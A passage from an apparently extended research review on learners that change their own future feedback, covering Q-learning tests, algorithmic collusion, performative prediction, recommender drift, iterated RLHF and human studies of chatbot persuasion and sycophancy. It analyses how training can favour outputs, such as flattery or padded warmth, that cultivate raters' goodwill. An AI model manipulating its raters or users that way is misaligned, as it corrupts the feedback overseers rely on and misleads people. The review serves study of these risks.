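Working through the first moves by hand suggests why. Suppose a learner cooperates 30 times, scoring 0 each time, before its first random defection. That defection scores ½, which cancels the artificial memory and brings Q(defect) to 0. The next cooperative move scores −1, but Q(cooperate) falls only to −1/31. Q(defect) is now higher than Q(cooperate), so the learner defects again. After three moves Q(defect) has dropped to −0.1, and the learner returns to cooperating. Its first cooperative move scores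 −1 and lowers Q(cooperate) to about −0.06, which is still higher than Q(defect).

If the random defection comes after only three cooperative moves, the first reward of −1 lowers Q(cooperate) to −0.25. The learner defects for longer before trying cooperation again, which lowers Q(cooperate) to −0.4, and the next attempt lowers it to −0.5. Q(defect) can't go below −0.5, so Q(cooperate) never becomes the higher value again except through an unlikely run of random moves. The artificial memory and the cooperative starting state make a learner more likely to build up a long record of cooperation before it finds out that defecting gives a higher immediate reward.

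Krueger and colleagues extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, and the cooperation persisted. They acknowledge that they haven't proved it is permanent, but by the end of the longer runs the first 3,000 steps made up only 6 per cent of the data, so the averages did not simply reflect a lucky start.

The use of plain averages matters too. Many versions of Q-learning have a fixed learning rate, α, and move the estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new reward, so that old data fade. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that a single learner would then stop cooperating. Suppose Q(defect) leads by d, and a defection that scores −½ removes the lead. The learner cooperates and scores −1, because its last move was a defection. After these two updates, Q(defect) leads again by

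(1 − α)d + α/2

This is always positive, so the learner immediately returns to defecting. Every attempt to resume cooperation fails in the same way and lowers Q(cooperate) further. With plain averages, a single bad score has little effect on Q(cooperate) after a long record of cooperation. The failure that Krueger and colleagues found is therefore real, but it may be specific to this way of averaging.

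### Pricing algorithms that cooperate without memory

Economists have studied a similar effect in pricing software. There, cooperating means competing sellers keep their prices high, and regulators worry that learning algorithms could do this without anyone intending it.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses two Q-learners, Alice and Bob, who each start a round with two dollars. They can keep the money or put it into a shared pool, which is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2 and then split equally. Each learner always earns more by keeping the money, but both earn more if both contribute than if neither does. Neither learner records the other's moves, so neither can punish the other for keeping the money. In simulations, they mostly kept the money when g was low, but cooperated in irregular cycles when g was high.

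The cycles resemble those of the single learner. While both cooperate, random defections bring high rewards, and eventually Alice switches to defecting. Bob then does badly by cooperating and soon switches too. Joint defection quickly lowers both learners' estimates of defection's value. Their estimates for cooperation still reflect the period when both cooperated, because neither learner tries it often enough to change them much. So both return to cooperation at nearly the same time, and Alice never gathers much data on cooperating with a defector. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between independently learned estimates *spontaneous coupling*.

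They prove that it can last in a simplified model, where a smooth average flow replaces the random updates and both players start with the same estimates. Some starting estimates then lead to lasting cooperation, provided that

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

With more exploration than this, the players always end up defecting. At g = 4/3, the ratio of the loss from cooperating to the gain from the other player's cooperation is the same as in the unit test, and the limit is about 0.29. The single learner's two averages give the same limit. If the learner rarely changes its favoured action, the two probabilities differ most when it favours each action half the time. The difference is then (1 − ε)², which is above ½ only if ε is below about 0.29.

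Banchio and Mantegazza's formulas imply a shared estimate of −0.05 on the unit test's scale at ε = 0.1, with cooperation on 89 per cent of moves. The single learners came close, at −0.07 and 86 per cent. They should do slightly worse than two players, because a single learner's first cooperative move after a defection always scores −1, while two players avoid that loss if they switch back together.

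Coupling disappears if both estimates change at the same speed. One way to do this is to update both after every move, using for the action not taken the reward it would have earned against the same opponent. This also works for the single learner, because defecting scores half a point more for any given previous move, so Q(defect) would stay higher. With a rater, it would require her to mark both a plain and a cultivating answer while in the same mood.

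### Does the cooperation last?

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, reach the opposite conclusion about the long run. In a version dated August 2026, they prove that two memoryless Q-learners almost always defect in the long run as exploration becomes very rare, for a class of games including the prisoner's dilemma. Their proof keeps the learning rate fixed and treats the updates as separate random steps.

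The proof compares how easily the system leaves each of its resting points. Without exploration, the players could cooperate forever. But a single random move can start a chain of changes that leads, perhaps through other resting points, to joint defection. Leaving the most stable form of joint defection takes two random moves at once. If random moves have a small probability ε, one such move has a probability of order ε and two at once have a probability of order ε², so as ε shrinks, the players spend nearly all their time defecting.

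Q-learning can take a very long time to favour later reward. In simulated price competition, Xu and Zhao found that the time needed grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. This happens because Q-learning adds the discounted value of the best action to its estimate for whichever action it has just tried. Exploring a bad price therefore raises that price's estimate again and undoes earlier progress. A learner with a discount factor of zero doesn't add this value, so it should avoid much of the delay.

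Xu and Zhao's simulations of the prisoner's dilemma also weaken Banchio and Mantegazza's theory, whose formulas imply that the discount factor has no effect on how often the players cooperate. When Xu and Zhao cut the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.01, cooperation fell substantially for values of g up to 1.6, including 4/3, the value that matches the unit test. They attribute such gaps between theory and simulation to small differences between the players, which the smooth model excludes by assumption.

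The proof depends on those differences, which have no equivalent for a single learner playing against its own previous move. Joint cooperation breaks down when one player keeps defecting while the other keeps cooperating and losing. A single learner can exploit a cooperative previous move for only one step, because its previous move is then a defection. The proof of eventual defection therefore doesn't apply to the unit test. The proof of lasting coupling doesn't apply either, because it leaves out the one-step delay. Present and previous moves are still correlated in the unit test, and the results depend on that correlation.

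Other results show that cooperation depends heavily on how the algorithms explore. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) keeps exploration rates constant, as Krueger and colleagues did, but lets each player choose its algorithm's rate in advance. In every equilibrium of that game, both players earn more than they would by always defecting. Yet cooperation fails if one algorithm explores and the other never does. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derives an exact relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether players end up cooperating. According to Conjeaud, Dolgopolov finds that only defection survives under ε-greedy exploration, but some cooperation can survive if players explore actions with worse estimated values less often.

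*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies an agent that plays against a copy of itself, which removes the differences between players. But its learners remember the previous round and can therefore respond to a defection, whereas the learner in the unit test observes nothing.

### Environments that respond to a policy

The unit test also resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A person may take a closed box alone, or that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes always adds $1,000, but people who take only the closed box usually leave with far more.

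*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) generalises the puzzle to a *Newcomblike decision process*, where rewards and state changes may depend directly on the agent's policy as well as its action. In the paper's example, other drivers cut in front of self-driving cars more often because the cars are known to be cautious, regardless of how a particular car drives that day.

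In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p expects 10p from taking one box and 10p + 5 from taking both. Dividing these by 10 and subtracting 1 gives p − 1 and p − ½, which are the expected scores for cooperating and defecting in the unit test when the learner has been cooperating with probability p, so cooperating corresponds to taking one box.

Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner, which chooses actions by their estimated values as Q-learning does, can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. Every action such a policy takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows the policy. The proof assumes that the estimates become accurate and that exploration fades without ever stopping. For a learner that plays against its own policy in a symmetric game, the ratifiable policies are the Nash equilibria, where neither side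 gains by changing only its own move. Always defecting is therefore the only ratifiable policy in the unit test.

The cooperating runs don't contradict this, because the learners in them never settle and keep switching between actions. Only the proportion of cooperative moves stays roughly constant. Bell and colleagues show that some value-based learners in other problems can never settle on a policy, and that the frequencies of their actions may still become stable.

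Philosophers have two main accounts of how to choose in such cases. *Evidential decision theory* treats an action as evidence about the world, including things the action can't affect, and so recommends taking one box. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes and recommends taking both. Q-learning's averages are evidential in form, since each is the average reward on the occasions when the learner took that action, whatever produced the reward. But the program only stores two averages and doesn't reason about evidence, and the average for cooperating can be higher only while the policy keeps changing. Under a fixed policy, the present move gives no information about the previous one, and the average is higher for defecting, which is also what causal decision theory recommends.

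Some researchers want learners to do better in Newcomb's problem. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that evaluates policies by their worst-case results. It learned to take one box, which is an improvement if the aim is more reward. When a rater's mood carries over between episodes, the corresponding choice is to cultivate her good mood, so a learner designed to succeed in such problems might reveal an incentive that ordinary methods hide. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a short paper on robots, addresses the opposite problem. Its unmodified learners chose the action with the highest expected utility, and it proposed borrowing from causal decision theory for cases where that is undesirable.

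The person who gives the reward may also reason in one of these ways. Oesterheld (2019) considers an overseer who scores each action by its expected utility, and shows that either the agent's decision theory or the overseer's may determine the agent's behaviour, depending on the situation.

### Relevance to language models

Developers mostly train language models with policy gradients, which on average give no credit for a bonus that arrives whatever the model does, so the Q-learning result has little direct bearing on these models. It is more relevant to recommenders that predict a value for each item and show the item with the highest value, such as the video service that Carroll and colleagues describe.

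The correlation could still affect a language model through its reward model, which, like Q-learning, estimates the average score for each kind of output. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot, each with its own raters. One version always pads its answers with warmth and the other never does. In the goodwill example with a carry-over of 0.8, padded answers score 0.2 higher on average. A reward model fitted to all these scores, with no information about goodwill, would therefore score padded answers 0.2 higher. A policy gradient with a discount factor of zero would then train the next chatbot to pad its answers, even though every rater would give the plain answer a higher score at any given moment.

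No one seems to have tested for this effect in a language model, and it depends on how the company collects its data. If each rater saw padded and plain answers in random order, her goodwill would on average be the same for both, and the reward model would correctly learn that padding lowers the mark by 0.2. Side-by-side comparisons would also remove the error, unless earlier answers had made her prefer padding. Thumbs-up clicks from users who have each talked to only one version of a chatbot involve neither random ordering nor side-by-side comparison, so they lack both protections.

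## Drift with and without an incentive: the simulated news service

In the unit tests, a learner can change its later data only by making a move that lowers its present score, so the move shows that training has favoured the change. Real services rarely give such a clear sign. If a news app shows a reader more football, she may come to like football more, whatever the app's training rewards. *Drift* here means a change in people caused by a learner's outputs. A learner *pursues* drift if training has favoured some of its outputs because of the change they cause. An observer sees the same change in the reader whether or not the app pursues it.

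Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They argue that anyone who chooses a recommender also chooses how its users will change, and that training over a long horizon adds a direct incentive to change them. Readers may also become interested in football because of a World Cup, whatever the system recommends. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore model both the shifts that a system causes and those that would have happened anyway.

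### Ten types of user and ten types of article

Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service to find out whether population-based training makes a recommender pursue drift. The service has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type x has a loyalty, g_x, and ten interests, W_x,y, one for each article type y. Every step goes like this:

1. A user arrives. The chance that she belongs to type x is proportional to e^(g_x).
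2. The recommender sees her type and puts an article of type ŷ in the top position.
3. She clicks on an article. The chance that it is of type y is proportional to e^(W_x,y).
4. The loyalty and interests of her whole type change.

The changes in step 4 follow two rules:

new g_x = g_x + α₁ × W_x,ŷ

new W_x,ŷ = W_x,ŷ + α₂

The program then divides each of the type's ten interests by the square root of the sum of their squares, so growth in one interest shrinks the others. The rates are α₁ = 0.03 and α₂ = 0.003. The loyalty rule represents self-selection, since people return to a service that shows them what they like. The interest rule represents the illusory truth effect, in which people find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

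Suppose a type starts equally interested in every kind of article, with each interest at 0.32. If the service shows it the same kind of article 100 times, that interest rises to about 0.56 and the others fall to about 0.28. Loyalty can change faster. A hundred visits can raise it by up to 3 points, which would take a type from 10 per cent of visits to about 69 per cent if the other types' loyalty stayed the same. More visits also give a type more chances to gain loyalty, so a small lead tends to grow.

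The top article affects later clicks but not the one in step 3. The learner is a small neural network trained by gradient descent to predict each click, and it samples the top article from its predicted probabilities. Its updates therefore don't reward a recommendation for making later clicks easier to predict.

Each of the 20 trials used 20 learners. Every learner had its own copy of the service, and all the copies started with identical users. Every ten steps, population-based training compared the learners' accuracy and replaced the worst learners with copies of the best. This outer loop only copied learners and did not change their hyperparameters. Krueger and colleagues also ran every trial without population-based training, using the same random seeds.

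### How they measured the drift

Let x be the type of user and y the type of article she clicks on. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), or who the users are, and concept shift is a change in P(y|x), or what a given user likes.

To measure covariate shift, Krueger and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current mix of users and the initial one:

Σ p_now(x) × log(p_now(x) / p_start(x))

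This is 0 if the mix hasn't changed, and about 2.3 if a single type has replaced an even mix of ten. The measure of concept shift is the cosine distance between a type's initial and current interests, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. It would be about 0.04 for the type that saw the same kind of article 100 times.

Population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also changed the mix of users and their interests faster, and the interests ended up further from where they started. In a typical run, users of a single type made nearly all the visits after a few hundred steps.

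### Why accuracy has to be equal

These results alone don't show that any learner pursued drift. An accurate recommender shows people articles they already like, which in this simulation makes them visit more often and strengthens their existing interests. Anything that helped the learners improve sooner, such as a better learning rate, would therefore also speed up drift, even without an incentive to cause it.

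Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared the amount of shift at each level of accuracy. If population-based training only produced good recommenders sooner, its learners should have moved their users about as much as ordinary learners of the same accuracy. Its learners moved users more than ordinary learners did above about 60 per cent accuracy, and less below that. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

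This is weaker evidence than the unit tests provide, because learners with equal accuracy may have been running for different lengths of time. Drift builds up with every step, and learners under population-based training reach a given accuracy sooner, which could explain why they had caused less drift at low accuracy. At high accuracy, drift may have produced the accuracy rather than the reverse, because a service left with one type of user is easier to predict. Comparing learners with the same accuracy after the same number of steps would address the first problem but not the second.

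The published formulas also don't fit the reported accuracies. Because the squares of a user type's interests add up to 1, no article type could attract more than about 24 per cent of that user type's clicks, and no learner could average 60 per cent accuracy. The program presumably exaggerated the differences between interests before drawing a click, or measured accuracy differently. Either way, the 60 per cent threshold is specific to this program.

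The simulation has other limits, several of which Krueger and colleagues point out. They built the drift into the simulation, so the results provide no evidence about whether news changes real readers. The pattern held only when the initial mix of users was nearly even and loyalty changed faster than interests. They suspect that if interests changed rapidly, learners would have to keep relearning their predictions, and the outer loop would have little chance to exploit drift. Ten numbers represent each user's tastes, and one user's visit changes every user of the same type. No one rates the recommender. A click supplies the right answer to a prediction, and the user would click the same way whatever was in the top position.

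### Stable points and optimal points

A separate line of theory studies the same feedback without asking whether a learner pursues it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. A bank that expects a customer to default, for instance, may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ, and define two kinds of model:

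- A *performatively stable* model has the lowest error of any model on the data that it produces itself.
- A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that it would produce.

They illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same mathematics works for readers. Suppose half of a service's readers follow politics and would click on a political story 70 per cent of the time if left alone. The other half would click 30 per cent of the time. The service predicts a chance of ½ + θ for the followers and ½ − θ for the rest. Its predictions affect where it places the story, which moves the followers' real chance of clicking to ½ + a and the others' to ½ − a, where

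a = 0.2 + 0.2θ

The average squared error is then

¼ − a² + (a − θ)²

The part ¼ − a² comes from the randomness of clicks, which no prediction can remove, and (a − θ)² comes from predicting the wrong chance. For the followers, three possible models give these results:

| Model | Predicted chance | Real chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to readers left alone | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
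| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Retraining leads to the stable model. The service starts by predicting 70 per cent, observes 74, predicts 74, observes 74.8, and so on towards 75. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the error function is smooth and curved enough and the data depend only weakly on the model.

The slope of the error shows why retraining stops there. When θ rises slightly, the error changes at the rate

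2(θ − a) − 0.4θ

The term 2(θ − a) is the effect of fitting the present data better or worse, and −0.4θ is the effect of changing the readers. Retraining treats the latest data as fixed, so it brings only 2(θ − a) to zero. At the stable point, the remaining term is −0.1, so the service could still reduce its error by exaggerating. Retraining leaves out this effect, just as a myopic update leaves out the higher marks that a compliment brings later.

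The stable model has nevertheless moved the followers from 70 to 75 per cent. This drift is a side effect, because the service was only fitted to the clicks it observed. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent when the real chance is 77, because the exaggeration makes readers more predictable. Similarly, a learner in the supervised unit test guesses one number badly to make the other less variable.

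Many researchers in this field regard the optimal point as the better goal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) warns that stable models can be far from optimal, and develops algorithms that aim directly for the optimal point. Such an algorithm would learn to exaggerate if it were used on these readers. In a comment on a forum post about the 2020 paper, Krueger called ADS slightly more general than performative prediction, since it also covers systems that don't make predictions. Krueger added that the paper's point was the incentive to cause a shift, a topic that researchers in performative prediction seemed to be approaching only slowly.

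With these readers, an outer loop can also make drift something that training selects for, rather than a side effect. If a stable model and an optimal model each served their own readers, the optimal model would have the lower error, so population-based training would copy it over the stable one. Ordinary retraining would then pull the copy back towards the stable point, and the result would depend on which process was stronger.

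### When readers change slowly

So far, the readers have responded only to the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the new data depend on the previous data as well. In one of their examples, where d_t stands for the data in round t,

d_t = (1 − δ) × d_(t−1) + δ × D(θ_t)

Here 1 − δ is the carry-over. A *stable pair* is a model and a dataset where the data stay the same while the model is in use, and no other model fits them better. The optimal model is the one with the lowest error after its data have settled.

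With a carry-over of 0.8, the stable and optimal models for the political readers are the same as before, but the drift is slower. The followers' chance of clicking rises from 70 to 70.8 per cent in the first round of retraining and reaches about 74.1 per cent after ten. Without carry-over, it would reach 74 per cent in one round. A researcher who compared only consecutive rounds might therefore miss most of the change.

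Lasting state can also prevent retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues give an example where retraining converges only if the data's sensitivity to the model and to earlier data is below ½, whereas the limit without state would be 1. They also prove that stable and optimal models are close when this sensitivity is low, so a learner can gain little by causing drift if its outputs barely affect people.

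### How far drift can go without pursuit

Users' tastes can settle far from where they started. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a loop in which users pick their favourites among a model's outputs, developers retrain the model on those picks, and users' tastes move towards what the model produces. Nothing in the loop rewards the model for changing users' tastes. They prove that, without outside data, the model can end up producing only one kind of output while users come to want only that kind. Which kind it is depends on the starting point.

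The main experiment mostly shows retraining amplifying a taste that the simulated users already had. They wanted only aeroplanes from the start, and in each round their tastes moved just 1 per cent of the way towards the outputs of an image generator. Over 20 rounds, the share of aeroplanes among its outputs rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent. When 90 per cent of each training set came from a balanced collection of real images, the image categories' shares stayed nearly even.

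Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Suppose clicks depend 90 per cent on how highly a service ranks an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality. In Hardt's simplest model, each retraining gives

new score = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × old score

Any initial error in the ranking shrinks by a tenth each round, so the service eventually ranks items by quality. Hardt proves that retraining can recover the right ranking under even stronger feedback if the developer shrinks or rescales the scores each time.

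These results differ in whether anything remains outside the model's influence. Hardt assumes that part of people's response does, and the balanced images play a similar role in Wei and colleagues' experiment. The news simulation has no such fixed part, because exposure changes users' interests themselves and nothing pulls them back. If a service changed what people regard as quality, retraining would fit the model to their new standard.

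Farina and Perdomo (2026) drop almost all assumptions about how people respond. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, they prove that any *no-regret* learner, meaning one whose average error ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, reaches a stable mixture of models. The result covers ordinary gradient descent under standard conditions, and it holds even if people respond to every model they have encountered. Farina and Perdomo see this as a reason why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback. But the hindsight comparison judges other models on the data that the deployed models produced, so the theorem does not limit how far people move before the process settles.

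### Feedback through the reward model

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to RLHF, mostly to cases where the reward model changes and the rater does not. In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly refit the reward model to judgements of the policy's latest outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes this as performative prediction, because each reward model shapes the outputs on which developers train its successor. The paper notes that the conditions for fast convergence to a stable reward model, one that refitting leaves unchanged, are not guaranteed to hold.

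Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, split the slope of the policy's long-run objective into two parts, much as in the example of the political readers. One part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other part, which standard training leaves out, is the effect of the policy's outputs on the next reward model. They call this effect *parameter steering*.

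They argue that leaving the term out is harmful. A myopic policy exploits errors in the reward model, and refitting that model on the resulting outputs can reinforce the errors. Adding an approximation of the term prevented this in small simulations and in an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model.

The apparent conflict with the case for myopia arises because Gauthier and colleagues assume that the judgements used for refitting reflect a fixed standard of quality. Under that assumption, a policy that accounts for refitting does better by avoiding tricks that the next reward model will penalise. If outputs could also change the raters' standard, a policy that accounts for later reward would also count the benefit of changing that standard, and so could pursue drift.

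## Whether the conditions hold for language models trained on people

In a simulation, raters change because a researcher programmed them to. With real people, training can favour outputs for their effect on later feedback only if the outputs change the raters, the change lasts until the raters next give feedback, and something in training rewards the model that caused the change.

Researchers have recently measured how chatbots change people and how long the changes last, but nearly always in survey or trial participants rather than in people labelling data for a developer. Whether training rewards such a change depends on how the developer collects and uses feedback.

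### Changes in the people who judge

The study closest to real labelling work, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), proposes that a person comparing two actions also considers what they believe the agent would probably do next. For example, a rater comparing a short road along a cliff edge with a longer, safer one will prefer the short road if they think the car drives perfectly, and the long one if they think it is clumsy.

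An experiment tested this on people recruited online. One group first watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying the rules, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen the car obey the rules (p = 0.015).

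Dandekar and colleagues call the effect small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The result is also based on 138 of the 259 participants, mainly because many failed the quality checks, and it counts only answers given with extreme confidence. The comparisons came right after the video, so the experiment did not measure how long the belief lasted.

Even so, it shows that side-by-side comparisons don't fully protect against general goodwill. A rater's belief about the agent can change which answer they prefer, so comparing two answers doesn't remove the belief's effect.

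Ratings also depend on what people wanted before they started. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Among those who got the chatbot, people who had preferred it rated the conversation higher than people who had preferred a human. But a language model scored the chatbot's replies as equally empathetic in both groups.

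Talking to the chatbot also made people more likely to choose a chatbot for a future conversation. Of those who had talked to it, 70.1 per cent did so, against 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Together, the findings suggest a loop in which talking to a chatbot makes people prefer chatbots, and people who prefer chatbots rate them more generously. But only the effect on later choices comes from random assignment. People who already preferred chatbots may rate them generously for other reasons, and people who come to prefer chatbots after talking to one may not rate them more generously.

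A model can also gain approval by misleading people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told language models to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models moved beliefs in both directions. People whom a model had argued towards a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those it had argued out of one. A later correction could reverse the false belief, but if the extra trust remained, later answers would still benefit from it.

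Raters may not notice such changes in themselves. In experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that AI systems amplified people's biases more than other people did, and that participants were often unaware of it. A developer therefore can't rely on raters to report that their standards have changed.

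### How long the changes last

The best figures on duration come from studies of political persuasion, because researchers have surveyed the same people again weeks or months later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults spent an average of nine minutes discussing a political issue with a language model set up to persuade them. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

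Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion after a longer delay. Their chatbots moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation. When 2,782 people answered again five to ten months later, the effect was 1.9 points, or about 14 per cent of the original. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In another experiment, a chatbot persuaded people to give more to charity, but four and a half months later it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

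If an effect fades at a steady rate and about 40 per cent is left after a month, the daily carry-over is roughly 97 per cent. At that rate almost nothing would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues still found 14 per cent. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that part of a change fades within weeks and the rest much more slowly.

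So a person's k depends on the time between judgements. If an annotator's tastes fade at the rate political opinions do, k is close to 1 when she works every day and about 0.4 when she returns after a month. The goodwill example needed a k of two thirds.

Those conversations were openly persuasive. It would be more worrying if a chatbot could change people gradually during ordinary use, but the best test so far found little sign of this. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations,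 equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The gap is too large for fading to explain. If the 21 points faded as quickly as GPT-4o's effect did, 8 or 9 would remain after a month. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

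This is good evidence against slow political persuasion, but it applies less well to a flattered rater. Economic policy comes up only now and then, while a chatbot can pay a compliment in any reply. The covert chatbot was also arguing against what people already believed, and flattery meets no such resistance. Finally, a rater's attitude to the chatbot affects every rating they give, whereas their opinion about economic policy rarely affects how they rate a recipe or a piece of code.

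Two month-long trials measured attitudes of that sort. Shi and colleagues, working with OpenAI, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (people could choose both). The researchers had assigned topics at random, and the topic made a large difference:

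| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Daily use alone doesn't seem to be enough. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end, even after controlling for their starting preference and topic. This correlation may not be causal, because people who want support tend to ask for it and receive it. The final survey came at the end of the 28 days, so the trial doesn't show how much of the shift lasted after people stopped using the chatbot.

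The other trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), exposed people to models that sought a relationship with them to varying degrees. Over four weeks, people's desire to continue using the models diverged from their enjoyment of them. A rating may measure only enjoyment, whereas a count of return visits also reflects the desire to continue.

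*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a reset that clears the chatbot's history but not its effect on the person. For three weeks, most of the 1,364 participants discussed a personal topic every other day with a chatbot that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a control group used no chatbot. The researchers cleared the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot had no record of earlier ones. Participants still felt more understood as the sessions went on, and this feeling grew faster with the agreeable chatbot than with the neutral one.

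Users' rating of how well the chatbot understood them was the only session measure that rose. Users of the agreeable chatbot found it more helpful than the neutral one throughout, but their helpfulness ratings didn't climb. Answers to "Did it understand you?" would have shown a developer both the immediate benefit of agreement and the carry-over, but answers to "Was this helpful?" would have shown only the immediate benefit.

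In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI's answer was correct and then stated how likely the AI was to be right in future. The stated belief didn't change in 67.3 per cent of trials. It was more likely to change when the outcome was more surprising. Biswas and colleagues point out that people may round their answers, which could hide small changes.

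An unmoved belief implies that most single outputs do little to change the rater, and that whatever she already believes carries over intact to the next judgement. In the terms of the goodwill example, b is usually small and k is high, at least over the short gap between trials.

None of these studies followed people who label data for a developer. Dandekar and colleagues collected the right kind of judgement, but only once. The other studies measured participants' opinions, feelings and choices, some of which resemble what a user expresses with a thumbs-up.

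In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the groups kept receiving different replies, so each rating mixes the effect of the latest conversation with the effect of earlier ones. A missing experiment would give every group the same chatbot for the last session, so that any remaining difference in ratings would come from the earlier conversations.

### Which model gets the changed rater next

A lasting change in a rater affects training only through the outputs she judges afterwards. Whichever model produced those outputs may benefit, whether it is the model that changed her or a rival. The common ways of collecting feedback differ a great deal in which model's outputs a rater judges later.

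| Source of feedback | Whose outputs the changed rater judges next | Does training reward the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted once, then frozen | Nobody's during the run | No |
| Repeated rounds with the same annotators | The next version's | Not through the update rule |
| Clicks from all users of one model | The same model's | Perhaps, through a click predictor |
| Public leaderboard with shared voters | Mostly other developers' | Very little |
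| A/B test with each user on one version | The same version's | Yes, if the effect is large enough |
| Return visits | The same version's | Yes, directly |

When the reward model is frozen, the annotators finish their work before the final optimisation begins. They never read what the policy writes during that optimisation, so its output can't alter their judgement. The policy can still exploit whatever the reward model learned from them, including a liking for warmth that earlier models had already encouraged in them.

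In iterated RLHF, the same annotators judge each new version of the model. If the first version gave them a taste for compliments, the second will learn to compliment them, but the first was not selected for changing their taste. Such selection would occur if a company ran two lines of models, each with its own team of annotators, and kept the line with the higher ratings.

Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing labellers fresh examples of the current model's behaviour between rounds, so that their beliefs about its abilities stay accurate. That should improve the labels, and the experiment with the driving videos shows why it might work. But it also means that the model's outputs would regularly influence the beliefs behind the next set of labels. They also warn that a developer could steer the labels by choosing flattering examples, and advise using a representative sample.

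Live user ratings speed up the feedback loop. If everyone uses one model and the developer trains it on their thumbs-up clicks with a plain policy gradient, users' extra goodwill cancels out on average. Most of the risk comes from an intermediate model that predicts clicks.

A chatbot with a memory feature might learn to be warm with some users and brisk with others. Its warm replies would then go mostly to people who had already received many. A predictor given only the latest exchange would attribute all their accumulated goodwill to the warmth of that one reply, and so would overrate warmth for everyone. Q-learning makes the same error in the unit test, but no one seems to have checked for it in a deployed chatbot.

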